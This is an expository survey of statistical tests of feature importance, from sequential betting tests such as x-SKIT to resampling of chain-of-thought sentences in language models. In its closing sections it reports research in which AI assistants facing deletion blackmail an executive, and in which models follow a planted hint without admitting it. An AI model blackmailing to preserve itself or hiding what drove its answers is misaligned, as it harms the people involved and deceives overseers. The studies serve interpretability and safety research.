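In a fair game, the mean wealth stays at 1 however the bettor plays. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching a wealth of 20. If this happened with probability above 0.05, these cases alone would contribute more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ to the mean, which is impossible. By the same argument, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ under the null hypothesis. This result is known as Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every round and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

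For $\alpha = 0.05$, the wealth has to reach 20. With a stake of one half and a steady payoff of 0.5, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 per round. It is 18.2 after 13 rounds and 22.7 after 14, so the test rejects in round 14.

Payoffs are rarely so steady, and a stake that is too large can ruin a bettor who is right. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the payoff is 1 for heads and −1 for tails. A stake of 0.6 gives the fastest long-run growth, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 16 tosses. With a stake of 0.95, each tail destroys 95% of the wealth, and the wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run although the coin is clearly biased. Teneggi and Sulam adjust the stake after each round with a method called the online Newton step, which starts at 0 and learns from earlier payoffs. (Their pseudocode adds each adjustment to a running sum instead of to the previous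 stake, which looks like a misprint.)

### The x-SKIT algorithm

Their local test is called x-SKIT, where SKIT stands for "sequential kernelized independence test". Each round has four steps.

1. Use the outputs from earlier rounds to build a function $\rho_t$ that gives high values to outputs typical of draws with $j$ fixed, and low values to outputs typical of draws without it.
2. Draw one representation given $C \cup \{j\}$ and one given $C$, and run the classifier on both. Call the outputs $y_1$ and $y_0$.
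3. Compute the payoff $\kappa_t = \tanh\big(\rho_t(y_1) - \rho_t(y_0)\big)$, where the function $\tanh$ keeps it between −1 and 1.
4. Update the wealth. Reject if it has reached $1/\alpha$, and otherwise choose the next stake.

Under the null hypothesis, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are independent draws from the same distribution. As in the one-shot feature test, positive and negative values of the same size are then equally likely, which makes the game fair. This holds for any function $\rho_t$ that does not depend on the new draws, so a poor choice of $\rho_t$ reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid.

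The function comes from the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two distributions that is calculated by finding the function whose average differs most between them, among functions that are not too large or irregular. A *kernel* $k(u, v)$, which measures how similar two outputs are, determines which functions are allowed. Up to scale, the best function $\rho_t(y)$ is the average similarity of $y$ to the earlier outputs with $j$ fixed, minus its average similarity to the earlier outputs without $j$ fixed.

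With the linear kernel $k(u,v) = uv$, this becomes $y$ times the difference between the two past means, so the test can exploit only a difference in means. In Case 4, the output is exactly 0 with region 1 fixed and follows $N(0,1)$ otherwise, so both means are 0. Positive and negative payoffs are equally likely, and the bettor cannot expect to profit even though the null is false.

The RBF kernel, $k(u,v) = \exp(-(u-v)^2/2s^2)$, treats outputs as similar if they are close compared with the bandwidth $s$. For Case 4 with $s = 1$ and many earlier rounds to learn from,

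$$\rho(y) \approx e^{-y^2/2} - 0.71\,e^{-y^2/4}.$$

This function is highest at $y = 0$, the output with region 1 fixed, so the payoff is never negative. If the test staked its full wealth each round, it would reject after a little over 20 rounds. In practice it takes longer because it first has to learn the function and the stake. A kernel is *characteristic* if it can detect every difference between distributions, given enough data. The RBF kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel is not.

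Each round needs only two runs of the classifier on stored representations. However, the test compares every new output with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Does faster rejection mean greater importance?

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects their nulls, because p-values do not provide a ranking. The more the two output distributions differ, the faster the wealth tends to grow. In their experiments, stronger dependence led to faster rejection, but they leave guarantees on rejection times to future work.

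The speed of rejection measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart, not how much the output changes. In the x-SKIT experiments, the bandwidth is the median distance between earlier outputs, so multiplying every output by the same number leaves the payoffs unchanged. The test would reject just as quickly for $f(x) = x_1/1000$ as for $f(x) = x_1$. Total variation distance had the same limitation. An analyst who wants to know whether a concept changes a risk score by 0.001 or by 0.3 still needs the difference in means.

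Rejection times also vary from run to run, so Teneggi and Sulam average them over 100 repetitions. They stop each test after a maximum number of rounds, and all concepts whose tests have not rejected by then get the same time. A higher maximum separates more of the weak concepts, but it also lets the test reject for smaller differences, as a larger $L$ does in the XRT.

### Selecting among many concepts

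The wealth after a fixed number of rounds is an e-value, because it is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. This leads to a simple way to control the false discovery rate (FDR). With $m$ concepts, suppose every selected concept has an e-value of at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha s},$$

where $s$ is the number selected. Each wrongly selected concept contributes $1/s$ to the share of errors. Since its e-value $e_j$ is at least $m/(\alpha s)$, this contribution is at most $\alpha e_j/m$. There are at most $m$ true nulls, and their e-values have means of at most 1, so the expected share of errors is at most $\alpha$. The proof never uses independence between the concepts.

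Teneggi and Sulam apply this one concept at a time. With 20 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the first concept must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third about 133, and the last 20. Because wealth multiplies, the higher thresholds take relatively few extra rounds. At a growth factor of 1.25 per round, reaching 400 takes 27 rounds, compared with 14 to reach 20. With the XRT, Bonferroni's correction for 20 tests would require at least 399 null statistics, compared with 19 for a single test.

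Their procedure loses some power. If two concepts each have a wealth of 250, selecting both would satisfy the condition, since each needs only 200. But the procedure selects nothing, because neither has reached 400.

The guarantee also depends on when the wealths are read. The procedure, as written, accepts a concept that reached its threshold at any time, even if its wealth fell again before another concept reached 400. But the highest wealth so far is not an e-value, because its mean can exceed 1. For example, a bettor who starts with 1 and stakes it all on one fair toss ends with 2 or 0, but the highest wealth is 2 or 1, with a mean of 1.5. The proof for dependent concepts therefore requires reading all the wealths at the same time, such as after the last round. With separate draws for each concept, the original procedure is also safe, because one divided by the highest wealth is a valid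 p-value and the thresholds match those of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

### Checks on artificial data

In the simulation from Case 5, x-SKIT ran 100 times for up to 1,000 rounds each. It kept the false rejection rate within the 5% level when $z_3 = 0$, and rejected faster as $z_3$ moved away from 0 in either direction. It didn't need a separate test of $1-f$ to do this. The linear kernel also worked, because fixing $z_2$ changes the mean output.

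Teneggi and Sulam also developed c-SKIT, which tests whether a concept matters across a population given all the other concepts. In the same simulation, c-SKIT with a linear kernel never rejected the null hypothesis, however strong the dependence was, while the RBF kernel worked.

The coloured digits from Case 5 show that a ranking can depend on the amount of data. With only 100 images, c-SKIT ranked the number of blue twos above the number of green fives as an influence on the predicted number of red threes, even though the blue twos had no connection to the red threes.

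### Animals: a test of populations

For real photographs, Teneggi and Sulam used eight vision-language models: three versions of CLIP, two of OpenClip, and FLAVA, ALIGN and BLIP. Each model classifies an image by comparing the image's representation with the encoded text "A photo of a [class name]".

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 images of 50 species. Its annotations describe each species and not each image, so Teneggi and Sulam tested only importance across a population. They used c-SKIT and SKIT, an existing test that ignores the other concepts. For each of the ten species that the models classified best, they tested the ten most frequent attributes and ten that the species lacks. (Their list gives the dalmatian the elephant's attributes, including tusks, which may be a copying error.)

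They ran the same two tests on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. To compare the rankings from different models, they used a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to disagreements near the top. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Method | AwA2: accuracy | AwA2: rank agreement | AwA2: F1 | Imagenette: accuracy | Imagenette: rank agreement |
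|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKIT | 99.50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 98.99% | 0.51 |
| c-SKIT | 99.50% | 0.46 | 0.57 | 98.99% | 0.54 |
| PCBM | 95.11% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 95.85% | 0.45 |

SKIT and c-SKIT leave the original models unchanged, so their accuracy is that of the original models. The F1 score combines the share of selected concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that the method selects. Each method selected its top ten of the 20 concepts. Ten of the 20 were present in the species, so an F1 of 0.65 means that on average 6.5 of the top ten were present. Random selection would give 0.5, so c-SKIT and the PCBM did only slightly better than chance.

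This comparison assumes that a concept the animal lacks should not matter, which does not follow from the definition of importance. Knowing that an animal has no spots can make "zebra" more likely, just as a clear region was informative in Case 1. Most concepts in this experiment had rejection rates above 5%, so absent concepts may often have carried information.

### Birds and everyday objects: tests of single images

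The CUB dataset annotates 11,788 bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as "has orange bill". Teneggi and Sulam applied x-SKIT to 100 of these images, testing 14 concepts for each. Seven were attributes the bird had that are more common in its species than in birds overall, and seven were random attributes it lacked. Teneggi and Sulam used the human annotations as concept scores, and drew representations at random from the images whose annotations matched those in the conditioning set.

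Testing every conditioning set would have taken too long, so each result comes from 100 tests of up to 200 rounds with random sets $C$ of a given size. A concept counted as important if more than 5% of these tests rejected. The Imagenette experiment used two images from each class. SpLiCe, a method that describes a representation with a few words, supplied ten concepts per image, and the four that the PCBM ranked lowest were added.

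| Concepts in $C$ | CUB: rank agreement | CUB: same verdict | CUB: F1 | Imagenette: rank agreement | Imagenette: same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

"Same verdict" is the share of concepts that two models both call important or both call unimportant. (The text of the conference paper once gives 0.71 as the rank agreement on Imagenette, but that figure is the share of equal verdicts.)

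The F1 of 0.93 on CUB is high, since calling all 14 concepts important would give 0.67. But the choice of concepts made the task easier. Restricting the pool to images with an attribute typical of white pelicans increases the share of white pelicans in it, which raises the average "white pelican" output of any accurate classifier. This would happen even if the classifier recognized pelicans only by the water behind them. The score therefore shows that x-SKIT detects informative attributes, but not that the models use them.

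With four concepts in $C$, the F1 falls to 0.88. Teneggi and Sulam expected the drop, because each additional concept matters less when more is already known.

The 5% cutoff for rejection rates is also less strict than it sounds. If a concept's null hypotheses are all true and each test rejects with probability exactly 0.05, more than five of 100 tests reject in about 38% of experiments. The real probability of rejection should be lower, since the tests are conservative and correct for the number of concepts.

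Agreement was lower on Imagenette than on CUB. All the models shared the same annotations and pools of images on CUB, but on Imagenette each model computed its own concept scores and the sampler was only approximate. Imagenette also has no annotations to check the results against, so Teneggi and Sulam plan user studies instead. Local tests can be useful when a concept matters more for one image than for its class overall. For example, the PCBM ranked "fishing" among the least important concepts for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but x-SKIT found it important for a photograph of a springer in water.

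### When the conditional distributions are estimated

A sequential test can collect evidence for as long as the analyst allows, including evidence that the sampler is wrong. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) examines this problem for tests of whether two quantities are independent given a third across a population. Earlier sequential tests assume that one conditional distribution is known exactly. If the analyst estimates it instead, a powerful test may eventually detect the difference between real and simulated data and reject a true null hypothesis.

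In one experiment, He and Sutherland shuffled the premiums in car insurance data among similar drivers, so that the null hypothesis was true. Two earlier tests, which had to learn the conditional distribution during the experiment, rejected it nearly every time. A third made fewer false rejections but had little power.

Their own method predicts each of the two quantities from the third, without simulating data, and bets on whether the two prediction errors are related. The bias from imperfect predictions is proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is small if either prediction is good. They did not test c-SKIT, but their method could replace it because c-SKIT also assumes a known conditional distribution and addresses the same kind of null hypothesis.

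It cannot directly replace x-SKIT, which concerns a single image and compares two sets of simulated outputs. But part of their analysis carries over. Suppose errors in the sampler give the bettor a mean payoff of up to $U$ per round under a true null. The mean wealth then grows by a factor of at most $1 + \lambda U$ per round with a stake of $\lambda$, so after $n$ rounds the chance of a false rejection is at most

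$$\alpha\,(1+\lambda U)^n.$$

If the two simulated output distributions are within total variation distances $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ of the true ones, $U$ is at most $2(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$ for x-SKIT. With $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.005$, a stake of at most one half and 200 rounds, the bound on the probability of a false rejection is 0.37 instead of 0.05. Raising the required wealth from 20 to about 146 would restore the 5% guarantee. The analyst rarely knows these distances, so it is sensible to limit the number of rounds.

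The CUB experiment largely avoids this problem. The images that match $C \cup \{j\}$ are a subset of those that match $C$, so the two samplers are consistent with each other. The test then gives an exact answer for the birds in the dataset, which may differ from the answer for all birds.

He and Sutherland also divide each payoff by an estimate of its typical size under dependence, so that weak dependence slows the test less. A similar change could help x-SKIT detect subtle concepts sooner. But it would also weaken the link between rejection time and the strength of the dependence, and x-SKIT relies on that link to rank concepts.

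## Words, prompt passages and reasoning steps in language models

BERT, a language model released in 2018, learned by guessing hidden words from the words around them, so it can also replace a word in a sentence. Burns and colleagues used this ability for an early test on text. They trained one BERT model, the predictor, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and another, the sampler, to fill in hidden words.

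When applied to all 95,518 words in 1,000 reviews, with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.15, the one-shot feature test selected about 4% of the words, or roughly four per review. It tended to select words with strong sentiment, such as "terrible" and "pleased".

A word can push the output up or down, so they used a two-sided version of the test with two redraws per word. If $y'$ and $y''$ are the outputs for the two redraws, the difference for the word is

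$$W = (f(x) - y'')^2 - (y' - y'')^2.$$

This is positive if the real output lies further from $y''$ than the other redrawn output does.

The FDR target of 0.15 isn't guaranteed here, because all words in a review share the same $f(x)$. For independent inputs with at most $N$ regions each, Burns and colleagues prove only that the FDR is at most $N\alpha$. The reviews have about 95 tested words on average, so with $\alpha = 0.15$ this bound is at least 14, which is uninformative because an FDR can't exceed 1.

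Burns and colleagues also point out that testing single words can miss features that involve several words. If a review calls a film "a waste of time" and the sampler has to replace "waste", it will probably put the same word back. The same may happen with "time", so neither word looks important even if the phrase determined the classification. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whole phrases, with a model trained to fill in longer gaps.

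### Prompts with random answers

A generative language model usually chooses each next piece of text at random, so one prompt can lead to many different answers, whereas a film-review classifier always gives the same output for the same review. An analyst can therefore compare the language model's output distributions for two prompts, even when both prompts are complete.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar proposed a test for this purpose in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and revised it in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). Its null hypothesis is that a prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$ give the same distribution of answers.

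1. Draw $k$ answers to each prompt.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are.
3. Collect the similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and the similarities between pairs with one answer from each prompt.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections. This is zero if they have the same distribution and grows as they differ.
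5. Shuffle the $2k$ answers between the two prompts many times, recompute the divergence each time, and rank the real value among the shuffled ones to get a p-value.

All $2k$ answers are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so the p-value is valid. Shuffling also saves computation because it needs no new answers. With $k = 10$, the test needs 20 answers, while an explanation randomization test (XRT) with $L = 10$ and $K = 99$ needs 1,000 outputs. The XRT could also shuffle existing outputs, since its two sets come from the same distribution under the null.

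The 2024 version described shuffling the similarities instead of the answers. This doesn't guarantee a valid p-value, because similarities that involve the same answer are correlated. With $k = 10$, there are 145 similarities but only 20 independent answers.

The statistic can miss large changes. Suppose a model recommends surgery or radiation with equal probability, and always recommends surgery after a change to the prompt. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a new one. The two sets of similarities are the same, so the test has almost no power, although counting the recommendations would reveal the change. The test easily detects the reverse change, where the model always recommends surgery at first and then recommends each treatment half the time.

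In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected the answers to stay the same for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, and to change for four others, such as comedian and child. The table shows how many results were significant at the 0.05 level.

| Models | Medical roles | Other roles |
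|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The contrast between the rows supports this, but a result that isn't significant may only mean there were too few answers. The divergences are also hard to interpret as effect sizes. For GPT-4, a divergence of 0.25 for the role of medical practitioner was not significant, but one of 0.28 for the role of machine learning conference reviewer was. An estimated divergence is usually above zero even when the two distributions are equal, so its size means little without a comparison with the shuffled values.

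### Altering a passage or redrawing it

An analyst who alters a passage compares it with one chosen alternative, whereas a test of the null hypothesis of local unimportance compares it with all the passages that could plausibly replace it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the word "woman" in a medical note about a pregnant woman affected a model's advice. Changing the word to "man" creates a note that the model may handle oddly. Redrawing the word conditional on the rest of the note would almost always restore "woman", so the word would look unimportant, like the duplicate region in Case 3.

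Changing a fact in a prompt also changes the wording, and language models can be sensitive to wording alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of the model DeepSeek-R1 on 14.9% of the questions, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it on 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions.

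They therefore recommend testing whether an alteration changes the output more than a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text does. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. They did find a clear gender bias in a different task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies.

A test of exact equality between a model's responses to two prompts may reject even when the prompts have the same meaning. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the differences that irrelevant rewordings produce in its null hypothesis. The paper develops the test for answers with two possible values, such as yes and no.

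The XRT keeps a passage's exact words on one side of the comparison, while the redrawn passages on the other side vary in both wording and meaning. A passage can therefore be important because of how it is phrased.

### Reasoning steps and exact draws

Many current language models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. To test one sentence of this reasoning, let $C$ contain the prompt and all earlier sentences, and let $j$ be the sentence itself. The analyst has the model continue from $C$ followed by $j$, and separately has it continue from $C$ alone, writing a new sentence in place of $j$. The null hypothesis is that the final answers have the same distribution in both cases.

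This setup removes the main weakness of the earlier applications, which had to approximate the distribution they sampled from, for example by training an inpainting model or estimating the distribution of a patient's age. A language model generates text from a conditional distribution given everything before it, so the analyst can sample exactly from that distribution by running the model with the same settings that produced the original text.

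The draws also measure a causal effect. In Case 2, a region the predictor never used was important because it carried information about another region. That can't happen here, because the model writes all later text by reading what comes before. If keeping the sentence changes the distribution of answers, its text caused the change.

However, the draws are exact only when $C$ is a *prefix*, meaning that it contains everything before the tested sentence and nothing after it. To keep the later sentences too, the analyst would have to draw a sentence in proportion to

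$$P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{earlier text}) \times P(\text{later text} \mid \text{earlier text, sentence}).$$

The model can calculate both factors, but it can't sample directly from their product. Almost any new sentence would make the exact later text extremely unlikely.

Each sentence therefore has only one usable conditioning set, not the $2^{n-1}$ sets available for one of $n$ regions. The sentences' marginal contributions still add up to the total change in the mean output from the start of the reasoning to the final answer. But they use only the order in which the model wrote the sentences, while a Shapley value averages over all orders.

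Researchers can still edit a sentence and leave the later text in place, but redundancy then hides the sentence's effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps, including deleting them, revealed little about their importance. It attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the remaining steps. The two lesions in Case 1 hid each other's importance in the same way.

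### A worked example

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem, and 80 of 100 continuations are correct if the model keeps one sentence, but 50 of 100 are correct if it rewrites that sentence. Keeping the sentence raises the estimated chance of a correct answer by 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.43.

For a significance test, we can pool the two groups. Overall, 65% of the continuations are correct, so under the null hypothesis the difference has a standard error of

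$$\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.067.$$

The observed difference is about 4.4 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00001.

Several studies of reasoning measure the change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $p$ is the distribution of answers without the sentence and $q$ is the distribution with it, the divergence is

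$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx 0.22.$$

The divergence also works for more than two possible answers, so it can detect a shift from one wrong answer to another. But it doesn't show whether the sentence helped. If only 20 of 100 continuations were correct with the sentence, the divergence would again be 0.22. Chance alone also produces some divergence. Two samples of 100 answers from the same distribution, half of them correct on average, have an average divergence of about 0.01.

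### Thought anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues applied this kind of resampling to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. They then generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Responses averaged 144 sentences, so testing one took about 14,400 continuations. The continuations generated after one sentence also serve as the resampled alternatives to the next, which halves the number needed but makes the results for neighbouring sentences dependent on each other.

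In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives the wrong answer of 20. In the thirteenth sentence it switched to a plan of converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. This method did not detect the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across all the problems, the forced answers changed most after sentences in which the model calculated. Resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model went back to correct itself. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

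A model's immediate answers can still be useful late in the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used the model's scores for possible answers at the end of each step. The preferred answer typically became stable well before the reasoning ended, often within a single step. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance, so later steps rarely changed the answer.

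### Requiring a different meaning

A rewritten sentence often repeats the original idea in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that uses only rewritten sentences with a different meaning. They count a sentence as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the original is below 0.8, the median in their data.

In the worked example, suppose that half of the rewritten sentences repeat the original idea and lead to a correct answer 80% of the time. The other half must then do so only 20% of the time, since the overall figure is 50%. Using only this second half raises the estimated effect of the sentence from 0.30 to 0.60, and the divergence from 0.22 to 0.83.

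This filter changes the replacement distribution. Local importance compares the sentence with whatever the model would have written in its place, including the same idea again. If the model would almost always write the same idea, the sentence counts as unimportant because keeping it changes little. The filtered measure compares having the idea at that point with not having it, so it can show that a predictable idea is essential to the answer. But when an idea is predictable, few rewritten sentences pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than ten.

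The idea may also return later in the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures an idea's persistence by rewriting it each time it reappears and counting the rounds until it stops reappearing. The paper then estimates the idea's importance from the continuations in which it never returns.

They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to delete an AI assistant. The assistant reads the company's emails and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 responses in which the assistant used blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), while sentences that formed a plan mattered more.

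This method selects continuations by what happens after the tested sentence, so it no longer compares two distributions given the same earlier text. A continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail again is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. This selection may explain part of the importance measured for planning sentences.

Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of inserting doubts or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another response, had average effects near zero on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Inserted text that doesn't fit its context can therefore make a model look less sensitive to an idea than it is.

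### Many steps, few large changes

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used the difference in means without filtering by meaning, so they measured the marginal contribution of a step. They counted how many of 50 continuations from each point reached the original final answer. The main experiments covered 180 mathematics problems and three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with ten responses per problem.

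Testing each step separately works badly with so many steps. In a response with 300 steps that have no effect, tests at the 0.05 level would wrongly reject the null hypothesis about 15 times. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit these errors, but Du and colleagues found that it reduced power, especially for long responses. With 50 continuations on each side, even a single uncorrected test would detect a change from 0.50 to 0.60 less than a fifth of the time.

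They instead assume that the chance of reaching the answer stays constant for a while and then jumps, which lets them pool the continuations from neighbouring steps. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changes the chance by more than 0.1. Such steps were relatively rare. With this threshold, ten steps could each raise the chance by 0.05, for a total of 0.50, without any of them being consequential.

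Easier problems had fewer consequential steps, partly because the model was often likely to succeed from the start. If the chance of success is already 0.95, no step can raise it by more than 0.05. Turning on the smallest model's extended reasoning mode raised the share of responses that were likely to be correct throughout from 24% to 61%.

Reading the text is a poor way to find the steps that matter. In one response, two sentences began by suggesting that there might be a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify consequential steps, and they did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements.

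### Influential sentences are not always accurate reports

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that a sentence changes the distribution of answers, but not that the sentence describes the model's internal process for producing the answer.

Macar and colleagues show that a model's written reasoning can affect its answer without revealing that a hint was the cause. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first part of each response to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the response. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

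A sentence can also state a decision accurately and have almost no effect on it. In a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues found that "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. Writing that sentence hardly changed the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

Sentences about self-preservation had a small effect, but something like self-preservation may still have influenced the models. Macar and colleagues consider their result evidence against such an influence, but not definitive, because the model's internal representations may differ from what it writes. A tendency already present in the model or the prompt would affect the continuations on both sides of the comparison, and removing a sentence about it would not remove the tendency.
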